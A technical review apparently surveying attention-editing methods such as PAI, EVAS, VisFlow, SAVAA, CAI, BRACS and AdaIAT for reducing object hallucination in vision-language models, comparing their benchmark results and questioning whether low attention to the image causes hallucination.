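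EVAS finds the head with the most qualifying patches in a layer and copies its attention map to the other 31 heads, which still apply it to their own value vectors. Descriptions became more accurate even though all heads in the edited early layer shared one attention map. In the best setting, with a threshold of 0.002, the edit reduced CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 51.0% to 36.4%, with recall unchanged at 75.2%. The same edit reduced CHAIR-S to 41.8% in layer 1 and only to 46.8% in layer 3.

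The result does not prove that density is the cause, because copying a map also changes the visual share, which is likely to be high in the densest head. Copying a head with the same visual share but a more concentrated pattern would show whether density has an effect of its own.

Zhang and colleagues also reran VAR on LLaVA-1.5-7B. CHAIR-S was 52.4%, slightly worse than the unedited 51.0%, while CHAIR-I improved from 15.2% to 14.5% and recall rose from 75.2% to 79.1%. By these figures, VAR leads the model to mention more real objects but hardly changes how often it invents one. The figures deserve some caution because they come from a rival team. The approach behind EVAS has had a partial outside check, because He and colleagues tested EAH, an earlier method from much the same team that also strengthens image sinks in shallow layers. EAH reduced CHAIR-S from 49.7% to 38.8% on LLaVA-1.5 and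 had no clear effect on InstructBLIP or LLaVA-NeXT.

### What the sinks carry

If visual sinks hold nothing useful, removing them should do no harm. Chen and colleagues masked either VAR's sinks or their own inert tokens on part of POPE, and F1 barely changed in both cases. They then added a penalty to HAVAE that reduces attention to inert tokens. Across four penalty strengths, CHAIR-S rose from 18.2% to between 19.0% and 20.2%, and F1 barely changed. The differences are small, but no strength improved either CHAIR score. This counts against the idea that sinks cause hallucination by taking attention that other patches need. It fits better with the finding in *Massive Activations* that sinks in a text model supply a fixed bias.

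Inert tokens may be left over from training. These tokens received almost all the attention in a version of LLaVA-1.5 that had learned to connect images with text but not yet to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues suspect the model learns early to assign visual features it cannot use to a few fixed words.

A sink can also become useful if its contents change. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu and colleagues edit the start token, which normally attends only to itself. For one layer, while the model reads the prompt, they let this token attend to the whole image and request. Later words still attend to the start token, which now carries a summary of the input, but they attend to it less and to the rest of the prompt more. Across four Qwen and Gemma models, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than with step-by-step prompting. On POPE the changes ranged from −0.4 to +1.2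 points, so most of the benefit is in reasoning rather than in avoiding invented objects.

The start token also affects how attention is divided among other tokens. In *Beyond the Sink Token*, Zhu and colleagues copied the key vector of the main sink, a token ahead of the image, to an ordinary prompt token in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Attention to that token rose from about 0.02% to at least 3%. Copying the value vector had almost no effect. The keys of image and question tokens also point partly in the same direction as the sink's key or partly in the opposite direction. For most queries, a patch whose key points partly in the same direction gets extra attention whether or not the patch is relevant.

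Their method, SHRINK, reduces this component in all keys at once, in heads that give at least 20% of their attention to the image or to the question. This changes the proportions of attention among the patches, which an edit to the sink's own logit does not do. Accuracy over nine benchmarks rose by 5.1 points on LLaVA-OneVision-7B and by 2.7 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but by less than one point on two other models. The gains on POPE were at most 1.9 points.

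### Which layers to edit

The methods also disagree about depth. The table gives their choices for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | Layers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PAI | 2 to 32 in the example commands | The start-token sink has formed, so its attention is surplus |
| VAF | 8 to 15 | The request takes in visual information here but attends little to the image |
| Devils | 5 to 18 | New words gather visual information here |
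| EVAS | 2 | Attention is widely spread over the image in the first two layers |
| CAAC's visual step | First 10 | Fewest hallucinations without damaged text |
| VHR | The second and the last 14 | Best results in ablations |

(SAVAA adds a choice of timing, since its amplification varies from word to word.)

Jiang and colleagues offer the most developed account of what the layers do. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, words for real objects give the image a high share of attention from layer 5 to layer 26. Up to layer 18, the logit lens produces words that have little to do with the patches, so the model seems to be collecting visual information that it cannot yet put into words. From layer 19 on, the decoded words match the patches. Jiang and colleagues then applied their edit to one range of layers at a time:

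| Layers edited | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 15.6% | 76.7% |
| 0–4 | 31.0% | 10.4% | 77.1% |
| 5–18 | 25.0% | 6.7% | 76.1% |
| 19–26 | 53.4% | 14.3% | 77.5% |
| 27–31 | 53.4% | 15.7% | 77.2% |

They take this as support for the middle layers, but the first row of edits shows that editing five early layers achieves most of the reduction that editing fourteen middle ones does, and F1 rises slightly. That agrees with EVAS, and with VHR, where editing the second layer alone reduced CHAIR-S from 49.7% to 40.8%. VAF's layers lie inside the range that Devils uses. PAI edits nearly every layer, but its rule works nearly as well when confined to layers 5 to 18. Most of these choices are therefore compatible for this model, because extra attention to the image helps while visual information is still passing into the text tokens and does little afterwards.

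Choosing which layers to edit by looking for signs of hallucination can lead to the wrong layers. Jiang and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell real objects from invented ones, using the share of attention that each head in a range of layers gave to the image. Its AUROC was 0.90 for layers 5 to 18 and 0.87 for layers 19 to 26, although the edit achieved almost nothing in the later range.

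VHR reduced CHAIR-S to 42.0% by editing only the last 14 layers, which is harder to reconcile with the finding that Devils had no effect on CHAIR-S from layer 19 on. The difference is probably because Devils increases direct attention to the patches, while VHR strengthens any head whose output depends on the image, including heads that get visual information from text tokens that already carry it. That indirect route may matter more in late layers.

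In Shikra, the right layers to edit also depend on the kind of edit. PAI lost all its benefit when it included the first few layers, but EVAS edits a layer at that depth and reduced CHAIR-S from 55.8% to 47.9%. Raising every visual logit in Shikra's early layers seems to do damage that copying a broad attention pattern does not.

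## The view that text is the problem, and that edits should be timed

Most of the edits so far raise attention to the image, let the softmax determine which other tokens lose it, and apply the same rule at every word. Some researchers argue instead that an edit should take attention from the text that feeds the language prior, and that it should be stronger at words like "bench", which depend on the image far more than words like "of" do.

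### Taking attention from the prompt and the preceding word

VisFlow, a method from 2026, suppresses attention to text in selected heads. Tang, Zhuang and colleagues found in *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* that many heads in LLaVA-1.5 give most of their attention to the system prompt, and that in some other heads each token attends mainly to the token just before it. They take both patterns as signs that the model relies too much on the language prior.

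VisFlow classifies the heads once, while the model reads the request. A head is system-dominant if the request tokens give more than 0.8 of their attention to the system prompt, and text-dominant if they give more than 0.3 to one another. The printed formula sums the attention of all these tokens, but the thresholds only make sense for an average. In the selected heads, VisFlow multiplies the weights on the unwanted text by $1-\alpha$ after the softmax and then renormalises the row. For LLaVA-1.5, $\alpha$ is 0.6 for the system prompt, in all layers, and 1.0 for other text, in layers 0 to 7, which removes the attention to that text completely. As printed, the rule for other text covers all the text in the request and the caption, although the diagnosis concerned only the preceding token.

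Suppose a system-dominant head gives 85% of its attention to the system prompt, 10% to other text and 5% to the image. Suppression cuts the 85% to 34%, and renormalising the row gives 69%, 20% and 10%. Suppressing the system prompt therefore doubles the image's share, but it also doubles the share of the other text, which is the request and the caption.

VisFlow also strengthens image patches that attract attention from other patches. With that part switched on, Tang and colleagues tested all four combinations of the two kinds of text suppression on LLaVA-1.5:

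| Text suppression | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 5.3% | 58.4% |
| System prompt only | 18.0% | 6.4% | 61.1% |
| Other text only | 12.0% | 4.0% | 60.1% |
| Both | 15.0% | 3.8% | 63.1% |

Suppressing other text lowers CHAIR-S by three or four points and slightly improves recall. Suppressing the system prompt raises CHAIR-S by two or three points and recall by about three, so the model names more real objects but hallucinates objects in more of its captions. The evidence for these differences is weak. Every CHAIR-S score in the paper is a whole number, which suggests that the samples had only about 100 captions, and the captions stopped at 64 tokens.

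A masking test supports the same conclusion. When Tang and colleagues silenced the four most system-dominant heads, CHAIR-S stayed at the unedited model's 20.0%. Silencing four text-dominant heads in shallow layers reduced it to 15.0%, and silencing the four heads most focused on the image raised it to 46.0%. The system prompt includes the start token, so much of the attention it receives may be the usual attention sink. That would explain why suppressing this attention does little to weaken the language prior.

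The best evidence for text suppression comes from MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2, two models that condense the image into few tokens. VisFlow does not edit individual patches in these models, so the whole effect comes from suppressing the text. CHAIR-S fell from 25.0% to 18.0% on MiniGPT-4 and from 23.0% to 16.0% on mPLUG-Owl2, while recall dropped by 1.4 points on each.

### What a fixed factor does word by word

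The argument for timing starts from a test in which a fixed edit removed some hallucinations and created others. In *AdaVBoost*, the first version of their paper on SAVAA, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-NeXT-7B describe 200 images from AMBER twice, once without the edit and once with a fixed amplification factor of 1.2. GPT-5-mini then marked the hallucinated words in both sets of descriptions.

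The original descriptions had 520 hallucinated words. The edit removed 358 of them but introduced 302 new ones, so the total fell by only 11%, to 464. A stronger factor removed 135 of the 162 original hallucinated words that remained, and suppressing attention to the input text as well removed 22 of the last 27. Zhang and colleagues conclude that any fixed factor is too weak for some words and too strong for others.

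The counts show that the edit removed many hallucinations and added nearly as many, but they don't establish that different words need different strengths. Once an edit changes one word, the rest of the description can change too, bringing in other objects and other errors. A hallucination may disappear just because the new description never mentions that part of the scene. Any small disturbance, such as rewording the request, would probably also remove some hallucinations and add others. Comparing the edit with such a disturbance would show how much of the change comes from the amplification. The judging may also have inflated the number of new errors, since GPT-5-mini was told to count doubtful cases as new.

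### How SAVAA sets the strength

SAVAA estimates how likely the model is to hallucinate and amplifies the visual logits accordingly. The estimate combines two signals. One is the normalised entropy $\bar H_t$, which is the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities divided by its maximum possible value, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the probability is spread over many words.

Entropy misses confident hallucinations. In one example, LLaVA-NeXT wrote "camera" after "is facing the" with very low entropy, although the picture showed no sign of a camera. SAVAA therefore adds a grounding score. While the model processes the image, SAVAA converts the final hidden state of each patch into probabilities over the vocabulary. The grounding score $G_t$ of a word is its highest probability across all patches, which was low for "camera".

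SAVAA combines the signals into a risk score $r_t$, which sets the factor $m$ for the next word:

$$r_t=\min\!\left(\frac{\alpha\bar H_t+(1-\alpha)(1-G_t)}{\gamma},\,1\right),\qquad m_{t+1}=1+(m_{\max}-1)\,r_t$$

Here $\alpha$ balances the two signals, $\gamma$ controls how quickly the risk reaches its maximum, and $m_{\max}$ is the strongest amplification allowed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the settings are $\alpha=0.6$, $\gamma=0.6$ and $m_{\max}=1.3$. SAVAA also divides the logits of the input text by a number that doesn't depend on the risk, 1.3 for this model. Both edits apply only in layers 4 to 15.

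Suppose Qwen3-VL has just written "red" with a normalised entropy of 0.20, about what ten equally likely words would give, and a grounding score of 0.30. The combined score is $0.6\times0.20+0.4\times0.70=0.40$. Dividing by 0.6 gives a risk of 0.67, so the factor for the next word is 1.20. If that word is "bucket", with an entropy of 0.02 and a grounding score of 0.70, the factor for the word after it drops to 1.07.

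In the invented row from earlier, suppose the text tokens are the start token, with logit 3, and two words with logit 1 each, one from the request and one from the caption. Multiplying the visual logits by 1.20 changes them to 2.4, 0, 0 and −1.2, and dividing the request word's logit by 1.3 lowers it to 0.77. The visual share rises from 0.277 to 0.348. Without the text suppression it would still rise to 0.343, because the start token holds most of the text's attention and SAVAA doesn't change its logit.

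The model has to finish predicting a word before that word's entropy is available, so the factor at each word depends on the risk score of the previous word. If the model confidently writes "on a" and then invents a bench, the factor at "bench" depends on the score for "a", and the high risk of "bench" affects only the word after it. Zhang and colleagues support the score by showing that words with higher risk are more often hallucinated, and that this pattern is steadier than with entropy alone. However, they test whether a word's own risk predicts its hallucination, whereas the method needs the previous word's risk to predict it.

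The delay also leaves the first word without visual amplification. This may partly explain why SAVAA barely changes results on yes-or-no questions, although Zhang and colleagues attribute the small effect to one-word answers leaving little room for adjustment.

On LLaVA-NeXT, the factor may hardly vary. With that model's settings, $\alpha=\gamma=0.5$, the risk simplifies to $\bar H_t+1-G_t$, capped at 1, so every word whose grounding score is no higher than its entropy gets the maximum factor of 1.1. If most function words have low grounding scores, as seems likely, SAVAA will amplify after "the" and "of" as strongly as after a confident hallucination.

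### How much of SAVAA's gain comes from timing

Zhang and colleagues added SAVAA's two parts one after the other and measured CHAIR-S:

| | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.8% | 58.8% | 41.4% |
| Text suppression only | 31.6% | 52.4% | 39.2% |
| Text suppression and adaptive amplification | 28.8% | 46.0% | 34.4% |

Fixed text suppression accounts for between a third and a half of the total reduction, and object F1 changes by less than one point at each step. In a separate count on Qwen3-VL, SAVAA's captions were 0.7% longer than the unedited model's, so the gain did not come from shorter captions. Hallucinated object words fell by 19%, but wrong attributes fell by only 3%.

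The table doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because it has no row with text suppression and a constant amplification factor. Other results suggest that timing contributes little on two of the models. If the risk score directed extra amplification to the right words, a higher maximum should help. On InternVL3.5, raising $m_{\max}$ from 1.1 to 2.0 left CHAIR-S between 33.2% and 35.4%, with no clear trend. On LLaVA-NeXT, the lowest maximum worked best. Qwen3-VL was far more sensitive to the maximum, but the strongest settings also removed many real objects.

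The evidence for the grounding score is also mixed. With entropy as the only signal, CHAIR-S was 29.8% on LLaVA-NeXT and 34.2% on InternVL3.5, both within about a point of the full method. On Qwen3-VL it was 50.2%, compared with 46.0% for the full method, so grounding seems to help mainly on that model.

### Other ways to decide when to act

Three other methods time their edits without SAVAA's one-word delay:

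| Method | Trigger | When the signal is available | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAAC | Top word has a probability below 0.25 | After a first attempt at the same word | Multiply visual logits by 1.375 to 1.5 |
| CAI | High entropy in a deep layer | During the same pass | Raise visual logits according to similarity |
| BRACS | Mean visual logit below a threshold | At the layer itself | Smallest change to the hidden state that restores the threshold |

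CAAC's rule comes from *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, which found that hallucinated words tend to have low probabilities in InstructBLIP. If the top word's probability $p$ is below 0.25, CAAC recomputes the prediction with the visual logits multiplied by $1.5-0.5p$. This factor stays between 1.375 and 1.5 whenever the rule applies, so the strength of the edit barely depends on $p$. In captions of up to 512 tokens, CAAC recomputed 14% of tokens.

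The threshold makes the rule nearly irrelevant to yes-or-no questions. If "yes" and "no" have almost all the probability, the larger is around one half or more. Unless the threshold was different in the POPE tests, CAAC's gains there probably come from its other step, which evens out attention across the patches.

*See Only When Needed* (Lei, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents CAI, which avoids the second pass by reading the model's provisional predictions as they form. In deep layers, CAI converts the hidden state into vocabulary probabilities and computes their entropy. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, it edits the next layer's attention. In one of the paper's examples, deep-layer entropy was much higher for the hallucinated "traffic light" than for the correct "man", and it stayed low for words such as "the" and "at".

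The edit resembles PAI's absolute-value rule, but replaces its constant with a separate weight for each patch:

$$z'_j=z_j+w_j\,|z_j|,\qquad w_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c_j}}$$

Here $c_j$ is the cosine similarity between the patch and the latest text token in the lowest layer. CAI is meant to leave irrelevant regions almost unchanged, but its formula doesn't do that. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and a patch with zero similarity gets 0.5, the same constant that PAI uses for every patch in LLaVA. A related patch with a similarity of 0.4 gets 0.6. If both patches start with a logit of 2, the edit raises them to 3.0 and 3.2, so the related patch gets only 22% more attention. The latest token is also a word the model has already written, so the similarity map may reflect that word rather than the next one.

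Lei and colleagues prove that adding a multiple of the similarity to each logit is the smallest change, in a standard measure of distance between distributions, that raises average relevance by a given amount. The theorem doesn't cover the edit they use, which also depends on the size of each logit. They also prove that a small edit improves uncertain predictions, but they assume that the edit already moves the output in a helpful direction.

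With captions limited to 128 tokens, CAI's attention edit alone reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 56.6% to 43.6%, while PAI's attention edit reduced it to 54.8% in the same tests. This is surprising because CAI acts only in deep layers, and Jiang and colleagues found no benefit from a similar edit in layers 27 to 31. The entropy condition might explain the difference if editing every word causes new errors that cancel the gains. Running CAI without the condition would test this.

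On yes-or-no questions, most of CAI's gain comes from contrastive decoding, which Lei and colleagues add as an option. Average accuracy on POPE questions about A-OKVQA images rose from 74.8% to 77.1% with the attention edit alone, and to 83.7% when contrastive decoding was added. Their best contrastive coefficient was 3.0, compared with 1.1 in PAI, so CAI's contrastive correction is 20 times as strong. The comparison with PAI on these questions is therefore weak evidence about the timing of attention edits.

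CAI also relies on entropy, so it can miss hallucinations that occur when entropy is low. In an example from Lei and colleagues, the model hallucinated a plane, but entropy was too low to trigger the edit.

BRACS acts when a measure of attention to the image is low, so it can also correct a confident prediction. Jana and colleagues compute the mean visual logit $h$ at each monitored layer, which they found to be lower for hallucinated objects. If $h$ is below the threshold $\tau$, they look for the smallest vector $\theta$ that restores it when added to the hidden state. Because $h$ is linear in the hidden state, with gradient $g$, the shortest route lies along $g$:

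$$\theta=\frac{\tau-h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\qquad\text{if } h<\tau$$

Suppose $h=-7$, $\tau=-5$ and $\lVert g\rVert^2=0.5$. The correction is then $4g$, which raises $h$ by $4\times0.5=2$, exactly the amount needed.

Under greedy decoding, BRACS lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 47.8% to 40.0%, while recall fell from 78.9% to 77.3%. On POPE's adversarial questions, BRACS kept 28 correct "yes" answers that changed to "no" when the correction was always applied. But BRACS is not very selective about when it acts, since it intervenes in about 84% of the monitored layers. Varying the threshold doesn't isolate the effect of timing either, because a higher threshold makes corrections both more frequent and larger.

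An ablation raises doubts about why BRACS works. When Jana and colleagues corrected only the query, which is enough to raise the current token's visual logits, CHAIR-S fell by 1.8 points, compared with 7.8 when they corrected the whole hidden state. The full correction also changes the token's key and value, which later words attend to, and the vector that passes to the next layer. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on these additional changes, and not just on the token's immediate attention to the image.

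### The case for more attention to generated text

If text tokens carry useful information forward, suppressing attention to them could cause errors. AdaIAT, a method presented at CVPR 2026, instead raises attention to the text the model has already generated. Its developers analysed captions that LLaVA-1.5-13B, Janus-Pro-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each generated for 10,000 COCO photographs. The models gave each earlier caption token about two to three times as much attention when they named real objects as when they invented them. The difference in attention to the image was smaller, usually less than a factor of two.

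Position could account for part of this contrast. Invented objects tend to appear later in a caption, when the attention on generated text is divided among more tokens. If that text has 30% of the attention in total, the average per token is 1.5% after 20 tokens and 0.5% after 60. The number of image tokens doesn't grow, so the average per image token doesn't fall for this reason. Comparing real and invented objects at the same position would remove the problem.

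The results of the edit itself are harder to dismiss. The developers tested a simple version, IAT, and AdaIAT, which adapts the increase to each head, against PAI on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 49.0% | 13.3% | 77.9% |
| PAI | 31.8% | 7.8% | 77.7% |
| IAT | 29.8% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| AdaIAT | 31.4% | 8.3% | 79.4% |

Raising attention to generated text reduced hallucination about as much as raising attention to the image, and AdaIAT also had the best F1. The developers tuned the strength of each edit on the same captions they report results for, so all three edits may do somewhat worse on new images.

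AdaIAT also avoided the repetition that PAI produced in these tests. For a photograph of zebras, PAI's caption repeated the same sentences about the animals' positions, while AdaIAT's went on to describe the fence and then ended. The developers suggest that PAI takes so much attention from the generated text that the model fails to account for what it has already described.

These findings can be reconciled with text suppression because the methods edit different text. The system prompt is the same for every picture, and the request mostly states the task. The caption records what the model has described, and its tokens have absorbed visual information in earlier layers. SAVAA suppresses only the input text because Zhang and colleagues found that suppressing all text lowered F1 too much. Suppressing the system prompt, as VisFlow does, can increase attention to the caption when the attention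 row is renormalised.

VisFlow's other rule is harder to reconcile with AdaIAT because it removes attention to the caption as well. But it does this only in text-dominant heads in the first eight layers, where caption tokens may not yet contain much information from the image. Attention to the same tokens could be more useful in the middle layers.

Generated text can also mislead the model. Liu and colleagues tested text inertia and found that a caption can lead the model to the same false object even without the image. More attention to the caption should therefore help while the caption is accurate, but it could do harm once the caption contains an error. Inserting a false object early in a caption and then applying AdaIAT would show how serious that risk is.

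## Does too little attention to the image cause hallucination?

BRACS is based on the view that weak attention to the image leads to hallucination, so it intervenes when the mean visual logit is low. This view combines three claims, each of which could hold without the others: low attention predicts hallucinated objects, low attention causes them, and raising attention reduces them. For example, attention might be low late in a caption, where errors are common for some other reason. Raising attention might also remove errors that low attention did not cause.

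### Conflicting measurements on one model

Jana and colleagues collected about 3,000 object mentions from 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B and sorted them by mean visual logit into nine equal groups. About 28% of the objects in the lowest group were hallucinations, compared with 9–12% in the groups with more attention. *Same Attention, Different Truths* compared real and hallucinated objects in the same model and found no systematic difference in attention to the image.

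| | Jana and colleagues | *Same Attention, Different Truths* |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 500 COCO captions | 500 COCO captions |
| Layers | Not given for this test | 20 to 27 |
| Quantity | Mean visual logit, before the softmax | Visual share, after the softmax |
| Objects matched by position in the caption | No | No |
| Hallucinated objects | More common at the lowest values | Same attention as real objects |

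Both results can be true because they concern different quantities. The mean visual logit weights every patch equally and depends on the offset shared by the whole row. That offset doesn't affect the visual share, which depends mostly on the highest logits.

A comparison of averages could also miss the pattern Jana and colleagues found. In their main tests, the unedited model hallucinated about 13% of the objects it mentioned. At that rate, the lowest-attention group contains only about a quarter of all hallucinated objects. The rest came with more attention to the image, at levels where most objects were real.

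The choice of layers matters too. *Same Attention, Different Truths* focuses on layers 20 to 27 because, after the first two layers, attention to the image peaks there. But the paper also tests SVAR, a detector that sums the image's share of attention over layers 5 to 18. SVAR caught 72% of the hallucinated objects, and 65% of the objects it flagged were hallucinations, so the amount of attention in those layers has some predictive value. Jiang and colleagues' classifier, which uses each head's share separately, also worked well in layers 19 to 26, so averaging over heads may have hidden a difference.

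### The effect of position in the caption

In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) compared real and hallucinated objects at the same position, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and 5,000 COCO images. They averaged the attention on the 20 most-attended patches over all heads in layers 5 to 18. Real objects received more attention overall, but at most individual positions hallucinated objects received as much or more.

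This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the combined data reverses within each group. Suppose real objects get 20% attention early in a caption and 10% late, while hallucinated objects get 21% and 11%. If 80% of the real objects come early but only 30% of the hallucinated ones do, the averages are 18% for real objects and 14% for hallucinated ones. The hallucinated objects have the lower average only because more of them come late.

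Repetition has the opposite effect. It lowers the average attention to the image for real objects, because the model often repeats them and attends less to the image on later mentions. It usually mentions a hallucinated object only once. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

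Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found that a word's position alone predicted hallucination on LLaVA-1.5-7B with an AUROC of 0.834, slightly better than SVAR's 0.811. On the 13-billion-parameter version, they deleted the sentences before an object, which lowered SVAR's hallucination score for that object. Replacing those sentences with uninformative text had little effect, and Chen and colleagues attribute about 93% of the drop to position.

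SVAR also worked almost as well on that model when a blank grey image replaced the original and the caption stayed the same, so its performance there can't come mainly from measuring whether the image supports the word. With a prompt to mention the smallest and least obvious objects first, hallucinations came earlier in the caption and SVAR's performance fell to nearly chance level.

Attention did better on newer models. SVAR beat position by four to five points on Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, so on these models it probably captures something that position does not.

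Position in the caption may also explain conflicting findings about attention to the caption itself. The Prelim Attention Score, a detector from Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses strong reliance on the model's own earlier words as a sign of hallucination, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Seeing Or Guessing?* (2026). But AdaIAT's developers associated attention to earlier caption tokens with real objects. The Los Alamos score measures total attention on the caption, which tends to rise as the caption grows, while AdaIAT measures the average per token, which tends to fall. Because hallucinated objects come later, position alone could produce both findings.

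*TARAC* (2025) counted only the first mention of each object and still found less visual attention for hallucinated objects, averaged over all layers and heads. Counting only first mentions removes the effect of repetition, but not necessarily that of position. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured attention to the image over the words leading up to each object. Before hallucinated objects, this attention was lower in the early layers but higher in the middle and deep ones. The study discarded real objects that came after the first hallucination, so the remaining real objects tended to come earlier in captions, where attention to the image is usually highest. The higher attention before hallucinated objects in the middle layers is therefore unlikely to be an effect of position.

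Among objects at the same position in a caption, the averages in *HaloProbe* show no tendency for those with less attention to be hallucinated more often. This tendency should appear if longer captions lead to hallucination by lowering attention to the image, in which case matching by position could hide a real cause.

### What the attended patches contain

*Same Attention, Different Truths* argues that the content of the attended patches matters more than the amount of attention. It applies the logit lens to the most-attended patches in layers 20 to 27. When the model correctly named a suitcase, those patches decoded to "suit" and "lug", fragments of "suitcase" and "luggage". When it hallucinated a cell phone, its attention was on a blurry patch of ground that did not decode to anything like a phone. A detector based on this comparison reached an F1 of 79%, compared with 68% for SVAR.

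Chen and colleagues' blank-image test supports using decoded patches to detect hallucination. Internal Confidence, another detector that reads patches through the logit lens, fell to chance or below without the image, as it should if it relies on what the image shows. It was still less accurate than position on LLaVA-1.5-13B, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.83.

To find out why the model attends to these patches, *Same Attention, Different Truths* masks them in the image and has the model describe it again. The paper calls a hallucination that disappears "visual uncertainty", because something ambiguous in the picture seems to have prompted it. In one case, a round, ceramic-looking area led to "bowl". It calls a hallucination that persists "contextual prior". For example, the model may mention a microwave because the scene is a kitchen, and when those patches are masked, its attention moves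 elsewhere. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual uncertainty was about twice as common as contextual prior.

The split between two thirds and one third is uncertain, because a regenerated description may drop an object for reasons unrelated to the masking. When SAVAA's developers tested a fixed amplification, with no masking, a similar proportion of the original hallucinated words (69%) disappeared. Masking an equal number of random patches would show how many hallucinations depend on the attended region itself.

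### What amplification does to each type

Suppose a head puts 20% of its attention on the image, and half of that falls on a shiny patch that the model mistakes for a bowl. Adding $\ln 2$ to every visual logit raises the image's share to 33% and the patch's share from 10% to 17%. If that patch is why the model says "bowl", the edit strengthens the misleading evidence, and sharpening the attention would strengthen it further. Flattening the attention or moving it to other patches would be more likely to help.

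Amplification is more likely to reduce hallucinations that come from contextual priors. In those cases, the attended patches often decoded to objects that were in the picture, but the model wrote the word the context suggested. Giving those patches more weight might let the visual evidence override the prior.

If amplification prevented only the hallucinations caused by contextual priors, it could remove at most about a third of all hallucinations, and it might add to the rest. *Same Attention, Different Truths* reports larger reductions on LLaVA-1.5-7B. PAI reduced AMBER's CHAIR score from 6.9% to 4.2%, and Devils, which uses no contrastive decoding, halved it to 3.5%. Either these edits also remove many hallucinations caused by visual uncertainty, or the masking test overstates how common those are.

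One possible explanation is that the absolute-value terms in both edits can reduce a misleading patch's share of the attention given to the image when most visual logits are negative. Measuring that share before and after each edit would test this.

There is also evidence that raising attention can create hallucinations. In an example from Jana and colleagues, PAI added a giraffe statue and a boat to a correct description of people flying kites. Their threshold test on POPE's adversarial questions, where a higher threshold means more and larger corrections, shows a similar effect on a larger scale. Half of the questions are about absent objects, so accuracy and F1 together determine how often the model said that an absent object was present:

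| Threshold for LLaVA-1.5-7B | Accuracy | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 83.6% | 8% |
| −6 | 83.2% | 8% |
| −5 (published setting) | 83.7% | 13% |
| −4 | 81.2% | 25% |
| −3 | 79.8% | 29% |

Stronger correction also helped the model recognise objects that were present, so accuracy changed much less than the rate of false "yes" answers. The correction seems to have made the model more likely to answer "yes" in general. If low attention to the image were the main cause of hallucinated objects, raising it should not have more than tripled the false "yes" answers. However, BRACS changes the whole hidden state, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with attention.

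### Attending to the right place and still answering wrongly

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, tested whether models answer wrongly because they attend to the wrong part of the image. They compared attention on the region containing the answer, which people had marked, with attention on the rest of the image. In the deeper layers of several models, the marked region got much more attention per patch even when the answer was wrong. In one case, a model attended to the correct text on a product, but its answer seemed to come from a familiar association with the brand name "Logitech".

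*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports similar errors on altered pictures. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the relevant details in pictures of three-legged animals and modified car logos but still gave wrong answers, apparently based on what such things normally look like.

These findings can be reconciled with the AdaptVis experiments, in which attention on the right objects strongly predicted correct answers about spatial relations. A model can favour the right region whether it answers correctly or not, and still give that region more attention when it answers correctly. Attention on a region also doesn't guarantee that the patches contain a readable version of its text.

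Liu and colleagues then tried to make better use of the model's attention with a method called VEA. It uses about 100 labelled examples to find the layers whose attention best matches the marked regions. For a new question, it turns the attention in those layers into a smooth map, darkens the parts of the image that received little attention, and runs the model again on the same question. VEA raised exact-match accuracy by an average of 5.7 points across eight models and four tests, which mostly involve reading text in images. The largest gain was 11.1 points on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but because of memory problems the attention map came from Qwen2.5-VL, so this result isn't evidence about LLaVA's own attention. Gains on the Qwen and Gemma models were between 4.6 and 6.5 points.

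The gains show that these models often had useful information about where to look and could have used it better. They don't show that an attention edit would have worked as well, because VEA changes the picture before the vision encoder processes it. The tests also cover wrong answers about text, not hallucinated objects in captions.

### Redirecting attention changes the description

The best evidence that attention affects what a model describes comes from *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026). They gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels and asked about each panel in turn. They scored each head by its average attention to the panel being asked about and selected the top 100, about 9% of all heads. Most of these "gaze heads" are in layers 20 to 28.

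Adding a large number to one panel's logits and subtracting it from those of the others redirects a gaze head. After this edit to the gaze heads, the model described the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% by chance. It did so in only 14.6% of cases when the same edit was applied to 100 other heads, and editing all 1,152 heads destroyed the output. In COCO photographs, directing the gaze heads to an object made the model name it in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for other heads.

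In this experiment, adding such a large number gives the chosen panel practically all of the head's attention, including the part that had gone to text. Gandikota and Bau describe attention to text as untouched, but only the text logits stay the same. When they added and subtracted only 1, which is closer to the strength of published hallucination edits, redirection succeeded in 33.2% of cases.

Which heads are edited matters more than how much they attend to the image. When Gandikota and Bau edited the ten heads with the highest image attention relative to their layers, redirection worked in 10.0% of cases, about the same as for ordinary heads. When they edited the ten best gaze heads, it worked in 45.3%.

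Redirection was much weaker on the models used most in research on attention edits. It reached 39.0% on LLaVA-1.5-13B and 35.3% on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, where using other heads already gave 26.7%. Gandikota and Bau suspect that gaze heads develop when the vision encoder is trained together with the language model. The LLaVA models they tested were not trained this way.

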